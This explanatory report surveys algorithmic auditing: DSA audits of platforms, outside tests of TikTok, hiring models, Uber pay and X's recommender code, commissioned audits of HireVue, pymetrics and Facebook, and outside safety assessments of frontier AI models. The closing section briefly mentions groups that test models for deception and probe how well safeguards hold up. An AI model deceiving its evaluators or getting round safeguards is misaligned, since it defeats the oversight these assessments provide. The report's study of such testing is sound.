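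The Act allows a platform to change auditors, and X may have had other reasons for the switch. But as a result, an unfavourable finding that X had declined to act on disappeared from the next report. Albert asks whether this amounts to "audit capture", in which auditors come to serve the companies they examine.

### Audit opinions and the Commission's findings

A natural way to check the auditors is to compare their conclusions with the Commission's. So far this is rarely possible.

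| Service | Auditor's conclusion | Commission's action |
|---|---|---|
| X, advertising archive | BDO gave none in 2025 on duties under investigation | Fined X €120 million in December 2025 for this and other transparency failures |
| X, systemic risks | FTI negative in 2024; BDO gave none in 2025 | Still investigating in December 2025 |
| AliExpress | KPMG gave none on systemic risks in 2024 | Fined it €550 million in 2026 over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products |
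| TikTok | KPMG gave none on systemic risks in 2024 | Accepted a binding commitment to withdraw the TikTok Lite rewards programme |
| Temu | No published report by December 2025 | Fined it about €200 million in 2026 |

The amount for Temu follows from the total of €870 million that Scott (2026) gives for all fines under the Act in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*.

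An auditor reached a clear conclusion on the matter the Commission was investigating in only one of these five cases, and the Commission had not yet decided that case. Nobody can therefore calculate how often auditors and the Commission agree. A Commission finding against X on systemic risk would be limited evidence of FTI's skill, because FTI knew what the Commission suspected. A positive audit followed by a finding of non-compliance would reveal more, because it would mean that the auditor had missed something or applied a weaker standard.

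The gaps are also in the areas where audits would be most useful. KPMG found that the Commission's requests for information most often concern systemic risks, followed by recommender systems. Investigations can last for years. The one that led to X's fine took two, and under the industry's advice, auditors may give no conclusion while an investigation is open.

The Commission could end this practice by telling auditors that an investigation does not excuse them from reaching a conclusion. It had not formally addressed the issue when Albert wrote in December 2025. On 4 December 2026 it opened a six-week call for evidence on how the whole Act has worked, as part of a review it must complete by November 2027.

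## Tests of deployed systems by uninvited outsiders

Some of the best-known AI audits were uninvited, including the Gender Shades test of face-analysis software. Uninvited auditors can rarely see a company's records or question its engineers, so they mostly study what its system does. In December 2025, for example, researchers in Slovakia registered some TikTok accounts as teenagers and others as adults, without asking the company, and compared the adverts each account received. KPMG's official audit of TikTok did not examine a related matter, the platform's age checks.

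| Design | What the auditor collects | What the auditor controls | What the auditor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Copies of public pages | Only which pages to copy, and when | Anything personalised or behind a login |
| Simulated accounts | What the system shows to invented users | Each user's stated age, location and behaviour | How real people use the system |
| Matched inputs | Answers to inputs that differ in one trait | Everything except that trait | The real mix of applicants, and later human decisions |
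| Donated data | What volunteers see or earn | Very little | People who don't volunteer |
| Legal requests for personal data | The company's own records on volunteers | Very little | Records the company leaves out, and people who don't volunteer |
| Reading released code | The rules the company has published | Nothing, since no test takes place | Unpublished models, settings and data |

### Scraping and official research interfaces

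A scraper is a program that loads public web pages and saves their contents. The auditor chooses the pages, runs the program at regular intervals, extracts data such as prices or search positions, and compares the results. This works well for pages that look the same to everyone, but the auditor can't hold anything constant. If a shopping site lists its own products above a rival's, it may be favouring itself, or its products may be cheaper and have better reviews.

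Researchers used to get much of their data through interfaces that social media platforms provided. But X withdrew its free research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou belongs to a British taskforce on access to this data.

According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), earlier studies indicate that the interfaces that remain return different data from what ordinary users see. Platforms decide which formats, account types and historical records to include. A researcher who counts harmful posts through such an interface may therefore count only those the platform chose to supply.

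### Simulated accounts: adverts to minors on TikTok

The Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing minors adverts based on profiling. *The DSA's Blind Spot* tested whether TikTok complied, using a shorter, five-step version of the simulated-user test that Solarova and colleagues propose for official audits.

1. **Registration.** The researchers created pairs of automated accounts with German internet addresses. One account in each pair gave an age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The two shared a gender and an interest. The researchers kept the age gap small so that differences in taste between generations would not explain the results.
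2. **Training.** For one day, each account searched for videos on its interest, watched them to the end, liked them and bookmarked them.
3. **Collection.** Each account then browsed for an hour a day over ten days, at the same time as its partner. A language model read each video's description, and the account skipped anything off topic.
4. **Classification.** A second model examined three frames from every video. It separated formal adverts, which TikTok is paid to show, from promotions by brands and influencers, and noted whether the latter carried a label.
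5. **Comparison.** For each account, the researchers calculated the share of adverts that matched its interest. They then subtracted the share on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests.

The researchers dropped the pair of politics accounts because their feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which the model classified poorly. The feeds of the other six accounts, which focused on beauty, fitness or gaming, showed 7,095 videos, 1,346 of which contained advertising.

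The three teenage accounts received 28 formal adverts and the three adult accounts 515. But the teenage accounts were also shown 237 promotions by brands and influencers, most of them unlabelled. These promotions made up 89% of the advertising the teenage accounts received. They fall outside the ban because the Act counts something as an advert only if the platform is paid to promote it.

The promotions closely followed the teenagers' interests. For the teenage gaming account, 41 of 44 concerned gaming, compared with none of the 193 that the other two teenage accounts saw, a difference of 93 percentage points. The difference was 86 points for the beauty account and 84 for the fitness account. For formal adverts to adults, which platforms may personalise, the differences ranged from 10 to 16 points.

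The researchers conclude that TikTok's formal adverts comply with the ban. They have good evidence that teenagers see few of these adverts, but a sample of 28 is too small to show that TikTok doesn't personalise them. Three of the seven adverts that the gaming teenager received were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 that the other teenagers received. The researchers reasonably draw no conclusion from such small numbers, but they should be equally cautious about their finding of compliance.

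The result for promotions is much stronger. The test shows that TikTok recommends commercial videos according to a teenager's interests. A feed full of gaming videos will naturally contain gaming promotions, though, so the test doesn't show that TikTok targets commercial videos more closely than other videos. It also used only one account for each combination of age and interest, so it provides little evidence of how much results vary between users.

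### Matched inputs: CVs with different names

Matched tests apply the method of the correspondence tests to software. An auditor can submit the same CV to a program under two different names, but a human recruiter would probably notice the duplicate.

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested language models this way in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They collected more than 500 real CVs and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations, and gave the CVs names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women. Three language models then scored how well each CV matched a job. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in 11.1%.

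These percentages are shares of statistical tests, so they don't mean that white applicants would get 85% of the interviews. They show how consistently the models favoured one group, but not by how much. Wilson and Caliskan also simulated the hiring process, whereas a real employer using one of these models might remove names before scoring or have a recruiter read every CV. To find out whether a particular employer's system discriminates, an auditor has to test that system, which is harder and more expensive.

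### How many applications a matched test needs

Suppose a hiring tool selects 10% of men and 8% of women. The impact ratio is 0.8, exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule, so an auditor would want to detect a gap of this size. The usual approximation for the number of applications needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which means the auditor accepts a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does exist.

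n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.02² = 7.84 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

The auditor therefore needs about 3,200 applications per group, or 6,400 in total. Smaller gaps require far more.

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Applications per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 0.5 | 430 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.8 | 3,200 |
| 10% and 9% | 0.9 | 13,500 |

A test that sends 6,400 queries to a language model costs $320 at five cents per query, but $6,400 if testers can reach the system only through a recruitment website that charges a dollar per application. Rate limits can be a bigger obstacle than fees. At 50 applications a day, the test would take 128 days, and the vendor might well update the tool in that time.

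With only 200 applications per group, auditors would detect this gap about 11% of the time. A company could truthfully report that such a test found no significant difference, even if its tool discriminated.

Submitting the same CV under both names can reduce the number of submissions needed. Suppose the tool selects 7% of CVs under both names, 3% only under the man's name and 1% only under the woman's. The selection rates are still 10% and 8%, but the auditor now needs only about 780 CVs, or 1,560 submissions, because the other differences between applicants cancel out. The size of the reduction depends on how often the tool gives both versions the same answer. The 780 CVs must all be different, because submitting one CV 780 times would show how the tool treats that CV rather than applicants in general.

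Comparing more groups raises the required sample size again. An auditor who makes ten comparisons at the 5% level has a good chance of finding at least one gap by luck. A common correction is to test each comparison at the 0.5% level, which raises the sample needed in the original example from 3,200 to about 5,400 per group.

### Donated data and legal requests: Uber drivers' pay

Volunteers can also give auditors data from their own accounts. Some install a browser extension that copies the adverts they see, which is how the Ad Observatory studied Facebook. The data come from real people using the real system but cover only what those people can see.

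Uber drivers in Britain lacked the information to check their own pay. In early 2023 Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, which let the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. Uber stopped showing drivers the fares and also bars them from asking passengers what they paid.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used data protection law to obtain Uber drivers' records. The law entitles people in the UK and EU to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, to request their records, and Uber typically returned 40 to 45 files per driver from different internal systems. The researchers removed the drivers' names and matched payments to trips by time, because the files had no common trip number. They also held a session with 15 drivers to decide what to measure.

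The final dataset covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers compared inflation-adjusted hourly pay before and after the change.

| Average pay per hour | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Counting time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Counting only time on a job | £37.01 | £35.91 |

An employment tribunal ruled that waiting counts as working time, but Uber doesn't pay for it. Of the 114 drivers with records from both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change.

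Uber's average share of fares stayed at 25%, consistent with its claim that the share was stable, but the median driver-side figure implies that Uber now kept 29%, and on some trips it kept more than half. It also took a larger share of expensive fares. As a result, the amount Uber kept after paying the driver rose from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour on a trip. These two figures come from periods about three years apart, so inflation could explain part of the increase if they aren't adjusted for it.

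Company records are more reliable than screenshots, but Uber still decided what its records contained. From February 2022 until dynamic pricing began, the fare field no longer recorded what the passenger had paid, so the researchers couldn't calculate Uber's share for the year before the change.

The sample was also small, since Britain has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and people who request their data may be unhappier than most. Following the same 114 drivers over time reduces this problem. A larger problem is that Uber may have recruited more drivers, or demand may have fallen, and either could have lowered pay without any change in pricing. Binns and colleagues accept that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, so their study provides good evidence that drivers' pay fell but much weaker evidence about the cause.

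### Reading released code: X's recommender system

Researchers rarely get to read a platform's code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code directly. X is an exception because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, first in 2023 and again in a large update in September 2025.

The release runs to about 615,000 lines, too many to read in order, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from what users see.

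1. They listed the features that X described as live or new.
2. They found the code that assembles the feed and followed its links to each feature.
3. They set aside code that the current feed never reaches.
4. They traced every remaining signal to its origin.
5. They recorded a "dead end" wherever the trail led to something X had not published.

They found 13 dead ends, several of them at the most important points. To rank a post, X's system predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it and so on, then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results. The release contains 30 weights, all set to zero by default, and omits the values X actually uses. Readers can see that the system predicts replies, but not whether a reply counts for more than a like. The release also omits the models that make the predictions and the instructions that X's language model, Grok, follows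 when it labels a post as spam or low quality.

Without Step 3, an auditor could have made the serious mistake of accusing X of a practice it had abandoned. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying "verified" authors by four for their followers and by two for other users. Those boosts have since been removed or remain only in code that no longer runs. Verified status still feeds into the ranking model, but an auditor can't tell from the code how much it matters.

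A code audit can reveal mechanisms that would be hard to detect from outside. For example, X's published code lets Grok label a post's political leaning and can log how many left- and right-leaning posts each user receives. The logging is off by default, and nothing in the published code uses the label to rank posts. But outsiders can't confirm that X runs this code. In January 2026 X released a rewritten version, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse, so their findings may not describe the current feed.

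### Why a gap may not come from the algorithm

Personalised systems respond to the auditor's behaviour. The TikTok accounts liked and bookmarked everything that matched their interest, so small differences on the first day could grow into very different feeds. Running many accounts with the same profile would show how much of a difference between feeds is due to chance, but each extra account costs money and gives the platform another opportunity to detect the test.

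Systems also change while a test is running. If an auditor submits the men's CVs in January and the women's in March, a software update in February can look like sex discrimination. Auditors can avoid this by testing both groups at the same time, as the TikTok researchers did, or by submitting the CVs in random order.

Auditors often have to infer race or sex from a name or photograph. A name can also suggest age or social class, so a tool that reacts to it may not be reacting to race. When auditors infer the traits of real users, their errors tend to make discrimination look smaller than it is. Suppose the true selection rates are 10% and 8%, but the auditor assigns a fifth of each group to the other. The measured rates become 9.6% and 8.4%, and the auditor needs about 8,900 people per group instead of 3,200 to detect the gap.

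Even an accurate measurement may reflect decisions made by people outside the platform. If women see fewer adverts for an engineering job, the advertiser may have targeted men, other advertisers may have paid more to reach women, or the platform's algorithm may have predicted that men would click. The first two explanations don't make the result harmless, but they require different remedies. An auditor can rule out deliberate targeting by buying the adverts and using the same settings for both sexes, but competition from other advertisers can still affect who sees them.

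### Legal risks for researchers

Scraping and fake accounts usually break a platform's terms of service. The most common penalty is a ban, which can end a study suddenly, as Facebook's ban of the Ad Observatory's researchers showed. Requests for personal data and audits of published code carry much less risk, because the auditor can get the material without breaking any rules.

In the United States, researchers have also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that prohibits access to a computer "without authorization". Christian Sandvig and other academics challenged the law in court because they wanted to use false profiles to test websites for discrimination. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that merely breaking a site's terms of service was not a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court also narrowed the Act in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*.

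Companies can still sue for breach of contract. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after it published critical research that relied partly on scraping. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Even a weak case can cost a small organisation a lot in legal fees.

Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes Inioluwa Deborah Raji's plan to protect outside auditors in the United States. A national incident reporting system would help identify what to audit, an oversight board would certify auditors, and regulators would arrange their access to data. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues propose a quicker solution, which is for AI developers to promise not to sue or ban people who do safety research in good faith.

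A voluntary promise doesn't require new legislation, but if the company decides who is acting in good faith, it can still exclude its critics. Raji's plan would give that decision to an independent board. But certification could be a barrier for journalists and small campaign groups.

European law gives some researchers more protection. Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to let eligible researchers access public data to study systemic risks. The TikTok researchers argue that this lets them break the platform's terms of service. The Commission took a similar view of scraping when it fined X in December 2025, objecting in part that X's terms banned eligible researchers from scraping public data. It is less clear that a right to access public data also covers using fake accounts to like and bookmark videos.

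### How Article 40 has worked

Under one of Article 40's two routes, researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, and they don't have to belong to a university. According to the European Commission (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and take only the data their research on systemic risk requires. But *Platforms' Research API Data Access* describes opaque vetting, unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months.

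The other route, under Article 40(4), opened on 28 October 2025. It covers data the public cannot see, such as a platform's internal guidelines or records of posts that users have reported.

1. The researcher applies through an online portal to a national regulator, either at home or in the country where the platform has its EU base.
2. The regulator in the platform's country makes the decision. According to Tech Policy Press' *Time to deliver*, it has 80 working days to check the application and prepare a request to the platform.
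3. The platform can ask for changes to the request, and the dispute may go to mediation.
4. If the request stands, the platform has to provide the data under agreed security conditions.

Much of the work falls on Ireland. Its regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a team's failed application to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied through the Dutch regulator on the first day, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of the seven criteria. It did not prove that the applicants qualified as researchers, partly because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. It also fell short on independence from commercial interests,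 data security, the justification for the data requested, and the plan for publishing results without exposing personal data.

Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the process, so inexperience can't fully explain the result. They had prepared the application like a grant proposal, but the regulator treated it as a legal procedure. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They blame themselves for applying before the guidance was ready, and they support strict safeguards for such sensitive data.

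The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cites a Commission official as saying that no researcher had obtained access at that point. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report of a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, says that regulators still had not approved any application by mid-September. The route had then been open for almost 11 months.

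Some of this delay is normal for a new procedure, and official guidance has improved. Other obstacles will probably last. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) points out that researchers often need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the long application. Applicants must also justify requesting data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller considers these superficial. Code audits can help applicants identify what to request. For example, a researcher studying how X's feed ranks posts can use Bekavac and Mayer's list to ask for the values of the 30 ranking weights, although the Act doesn't say whether researchers can obtain source code.

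The vetted route is also closed to many people who do this work. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that applicants must be affiliated with a research organisation, which excludes most journalists, the group that Birhane and colleagues judged to have the most impact. Article 40 also covers only the largest platforms and search engines, so it can't be used to test an employer's hiring software or a bank's lending model.

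## Case reports of audits that companies agreed to

Outsiders usually need a vendor's permission to look inside its hiring software. A company that agrees to an audit can provide source code, internal records and interviews with staff, but it can also negotiate the terms. Three well-known audits from 2018 to 2021 had very different terms.

| | HireVue | pymetrics | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | ORCAA, a consultancy | Researchers at Northeastern University | Laura Murphy and Megan Cacace |
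| Who paid | HireVue hired ORCAA | pymetrics paid the university $104,465 | Facebook commissioned the audit |
| What the auditors examined | Documents about one type of assessment, plus interviews | Source code and data behind a fairness test | Policies and decisions on matters such as hate speech and elections |
| Who published the report | HireVue | The auditors, after giving the company 30 days' notice | The auditors |
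| How the company described it | "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised" | A "third-party audit" | "The beginning of the journey, not the end" |

### HireVue: one use case and a disputed press release

HireVue's software scores job candidates on recorded video interviews and games. In 2019, researchers called its use of facial analysis "digital snake oil", according to HR Brew (2022). The privacy group EPIC also filed a complaint, described in its *In re HireVue*, accusing the company of falsely denying that it used facial recognition. That December, HireVue told Fortune (2019) that it was choosing an independent auditor. It hired Cathy O'Neil's firm ORCAA, which did the audit in April and May 2020.

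ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. ORCAA read HireVue's documents and asked stakeholders, including HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, how the assessments could fail and how that would affect them. ORCAA arranged their concerns in a grid, discussed with HireVue which were most serious, and listed the steps the company planned to take.

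HireVue sent about 5% of videos to a human reviewer because the videos contained too little for the software to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this happened more often to some ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue then let the software score short answers, which closed the gap. But this may not have helped the candidates, since the software could give a short answer a lower score than a person would.

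ORCAA concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". This is a strong claim for an audit that did not independently analyse HireVue's data or test its models, according to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. ORCAA's eight-page report contains no impact ratios for real candidates. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own account of which improvements the company had made.

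HireVue published the results in January 2021. In its press release, HireVue (2021) called the audited assessment "a representative use case", whereas ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. HireVue also changed the start of a sentence it quoted from ORCAA, replacing "The assessments", which meant the ones ORCAA had audited, with "[HireVue] assessments", which sounds like all of them.

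HireVue defended itself in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) by pointing out that it had made the report public and that the press release named the specific use case. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, added that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case and that HireVue had not limited the auditor's access. If so, ORCAA was partly responsible for the narrow scope, but HireVue was still wrong to call the case representative without mentioning ORCAA's caveat. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

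HireVue also controlled how people obtained the report. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), a post on the auditor's website, directed readers to HireVue to download it. Brookings found that HireVue required people to accept a nondisclosure agreement to get it, which makes a report hard to discuss even if anyone can download it.

ORCAA recorded that HireVue had begun removing its facial analysis features before the audit started, so the audit can't have prompted the decision to drop them. News coverage still linked the two, as in Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021).

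### pymetrics: access to the source code

The pymetrics auditors had much better access. The company screens applicants with online games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, it has 50 to 100 of the client's best employees play the games, then trains software to find applicants who play like them. It tests each model before release on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who have stated their sex and race. If the model fails the four-fifths rule, pymetrics has to retrain or abandon it.

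In summer 2020, Christo Wilson and his team at Northeastern University checked whether the company did this. They received the source code, worksheets from seven completed client projects, and the full data for one of those projects. They also watched an employee build and release a model. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report five tests in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

| Question | Finding |
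|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use sex or race to score applicants? | No, pymetrics uses them only to test the finished model |
| Can a client get a biased model approved by supplying skewed data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Can an employee release an unfair model? | The software would allow it, but staff must complete a checklist of over 100 questions and a second data scientist reviews the work |
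| Does filling in missing game scores hide bias? | It affected groups differently, but not enough to change the test results |

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed. This result is credible for the question they asked, because they read the code and tried to defeat the test. But they had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule itself or examine combinations of race and sex, such as Black women, which New York's hiring law later required auditors to compare. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance or how pymetrics re-tests models already in use. Brookings adds that they published no bias statistics for the finished models.

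The payment drew criticism, although as a precaution it went to the university and did not depend on the result. The auditors argued that few people could afford to do independent audits if these had to be unpaid. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the report to the company by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes the payments as "up-front". But the contract that Northeastern University signed set three instalments, with the last due within 30 days after the project ended and the final report due within 60 days. The money could therefore still have arrived before the findings, as the auditors say it did.

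The tests were also less secret than the auditors suggest. They write that they did not tell pymetrics about their methods in advance, but the contract's work plan mentioned experiments with artificial training data, such as a group made up entirely of white men. pymetrics therefore knew about one of the main tests before the audit began, although it did not know how the auditors would carry it out.

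The contract gave the auditors more freedom to publish than ORCAA appears to have had. pymetrics could review a draft for 30 days and have trade secrets removed, but it could not edit the findings. If the findings were bad, the company could start fixing the problems and have the publication mention this. Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* provides the contract, the budget and a final report with one section removed at the company's request. The auditors wrote that report alone. The conference paper, which four pymetrics employees co-wrote, includes a note that the company's staff did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

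### What real applications to pymetrics later showed

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined what the 2020 audit had left out by calculating impact ratios for people who had actually applied for jobs. It used pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022, which pymetrics shared under an agreement that the company could not edit, restrict or veto the researchers' work.

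Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The researchers then tested each job separately. Of the 772 jobs with at least 30 Black applicants who had stated their race, about 82 had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. These jobs received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these jobs at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more of their applications would have passed.

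Pooling can hide such gaps when they run in opposite directions. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants for one job, and the reverse for another. If each group's applicants are split equally between the two jobs, the pooled rates are identical, but each job has an impact ratio of 0.67. An auditor who combines data from several employers, as New York's rules allow, could miss both gaps.

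The 2020 audit and the 2026 study can both be right. Wilson's team confirmed that pymetrics tested its models on a reference group before release, but warned that they could not directly check whether this group resembled future applicants. They considered re-testing after release a reasonable safeguard, although they had not audited it. Bommasani and colleagues found gaps among real applicants, so passing the pre-release test was not enough to prevent them. They did not single out the models that Wilson's team had examined, so their results don't show that those models were unfair.

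These figures are somewhat uncertain because about 60% of applicants had not stated their race. The researchers think this makes their count too low, partly because they had to leave out jobs with too few applicants whose race was known. They also treated "not recommended" as a rejection, although employers used the scores in different ways.

The company's cooperation also allowed an experiment that outsiders could not have done alone. pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 of them. Among people who actually applied for ten jobs, 4% were rejected for all ten, which is more than would be expected if employers decided independently. An audit commissioned by one employer could not detect this pattern.

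### Facebook: critical findings and few commitments

Facebook commissioned its civil rights audit in 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The auditors were Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a partner at the law firm Relman Colfax. They published several reports, including a final 89-page report in July 2020.

Although Facebook had commissioned the auditors, they criticised it publicly, most harshly for its managers' decisions. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* reports that they called the decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump a significant setback for civil rights, and thought the company's policies left the 2020 election open to interference. They also found its approach to civil rights "too reactive and piecemeal".

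Before the final report, Facebook had adopted policies against voter suppression and agreed to hire a senior official for civil rights. After the report, its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised that the company would carry out more of the proposals but said it would not carry out all of them. Rashad Robinson, who led the campaign group Color of Change, compared the report to "a road map without a vehicle". It contained no firm commitments from Facebook, and nobody outside the company could enforce its recommendations.

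The recommendations were also fairly mild. The journalist Casey Newton thought that Facebook could adopt all of them and still leave the hardest decisions to its chief executive alone. Murphy later credited the audit with important and tangible results, but according to the German Marshall Fund, documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen in 2021 showed a lack of progress on the same problems. The audit covered only the United States, so it could not address criticism of Facebook's conduct elsewhere.

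### A DNA standard that laboratories can meet without adequate tests

HireVue and pymetrics both helped decide what their auditors would examine. A written standard could reduce this influence, but only if its requirements are specific. Jin and colleagues show how a standard can fail. They examined five reports on STRmix, a program for analyzing mixed DNA samples that its developers say 91 American laboratories use.

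Suppose the police find DNA from several people on a weapon. An analyst estimates how many people contributed and enters that number into the software. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the DNA fits two explanations, one in which the suspect contributed and one in which an unknown person did. A wrong estimate can change this ratio. In a 2021 report, New York City's laboratory found that its analysts had underestimated the number of people in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. In some of these cases, the ratio wrongly favored an unknown person over someone whose DNA was in the sample.

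To find out how reliable the evidence is, a laboratory should therefore have its analysts estimate the number of people for each test sample, then count how often the final result is wrong. The standard ASB 018 does not require this. One clause calls for laboratories to "address" accuracy and error rates, and others call for them to evaluate what users enter and "consider" the effect of estimating the wrong number of people.

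A laboratory can satisfy these clauses with two separate tests. First it enters the correct number and measures the error rate. Then it enters a wrong number and notes whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down. Neither test shows how often analysts using the software will get the wrong answer in real cases, where nobody knows the correct number. The laboratories in Palm Beach and Maryland both used the correct number in their main accuracy tests.

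The standard is also vague about who should validate the software. It calls for laboratories to do this themselves, but Colorado's report opens with a memo stating that the software's developer had submitted the summary and data files. The developer's staff may be more skilled with the software than the laboratory's own analysts, so their tests could make it look more reliable than it will be when the analysts use it.

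The study has limits. Three of the reports predate the standard, and only Maryland's report includes a claim of compliance. Jin and colleagues deliberately read each requirement in the most permissive way, so their results show what the standard allows, but a strict assessor might reject some of the reports. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. The weakness in the standard's wording is still easy to check.

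### Why published cases are a biased sample

Companies can avoid bad publicity by refusing an audit or keeping the results private. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared what an audit might find. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the audit firm Parity, said she had turned down audits because companies demanded to review them before publication.

Companies can distort the public record by publishing favourable audits more often than unfavourable ones. Suppose that 100 companies commission audits and half of the audits find serious bias. If companies publish 40% of the favourable reports and 4% of the unfavourable ones, readers will see 20 favourable reports and two unfavourable ones. They might conclude that 9% of the systems were seriously biased, when the true figure was 50%. These publication rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. For STRmix,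 Jin and colleagues expected about 100 laboratory reports to exist but found only five in the public repository they searched.

Unfavourable reports are sometimes published, as Facebook's was, although Congress and campaign groups had pushed for that audit and were waiting for the result. pymetrics is unusual because it allowed outsiders to examine its software twice. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that pymetrics' current owner, Harver, did not respond to questions about the second study. The researchers acknowledge that their findings could discourage other vendors from sharing data.

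## Outside assessments of the most capable AI models

The companies that build the most capable AI models decide which outsiders may examine those models, for how long and with how much help. Outside assessment is voluntary for now, though Illinois will require audits from 2028 and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an auditor by the end of 2026. Most assessors test a new model for a few days or weeks before its release. In 2026 a few also worked on the companies' premises and read internal records.

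### Who assesses frontier developers

Government institutes are the largest assessors. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has substantially less. Both have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. They have had some of the deepest access of any outsiders. Governments seldom publish much about such tests, though the British institute publishes more than most.

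The non-profits are small. METR, which studies whether models can independently carry out long tasks such as AI research, has between 21 and 50 employees. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in models, has 15 to 20. SecureBio specialises in biological risks. Developers also use specialist testers such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which check how well a model's safeguards hold up. Altogether, perhaps a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier models.

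OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's models. A rival has the skills and computing power to assess a model, but it has a commercial interest in the result.

### The state of practice in January 2026

Brundage and colleagues reviewed these assessments along seven dimensions, describing practice at the end of 2025.

| Dimension | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent, and some developers don't name their assessors |
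| Access | Mostly black-box |
| Rigour | Very uneven, with little time and far less computing power than the developer has |
| Standardisation | Confidential contracts, negotiated case by case |
| Continuous monitoring | One-off snapshots, although developers keep changing their systems |
| Scope | Mostly the model, seldom the company's decisions or safety culture |
| Scale and independence | Voluntary, and concentrated among a few developers whose goodwill the assessors need |

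Assessors rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model, and often had only days. They could lose much of that time to tight usage limits, or to software faults that appeared only after hours of testing. Sometimes the developer updated the model partway through, which invalidated the earlier results. Companies often wouldn't promise to keep the assessor's questions out of their training data, and training on those questions could make the same test unreliable for later models.

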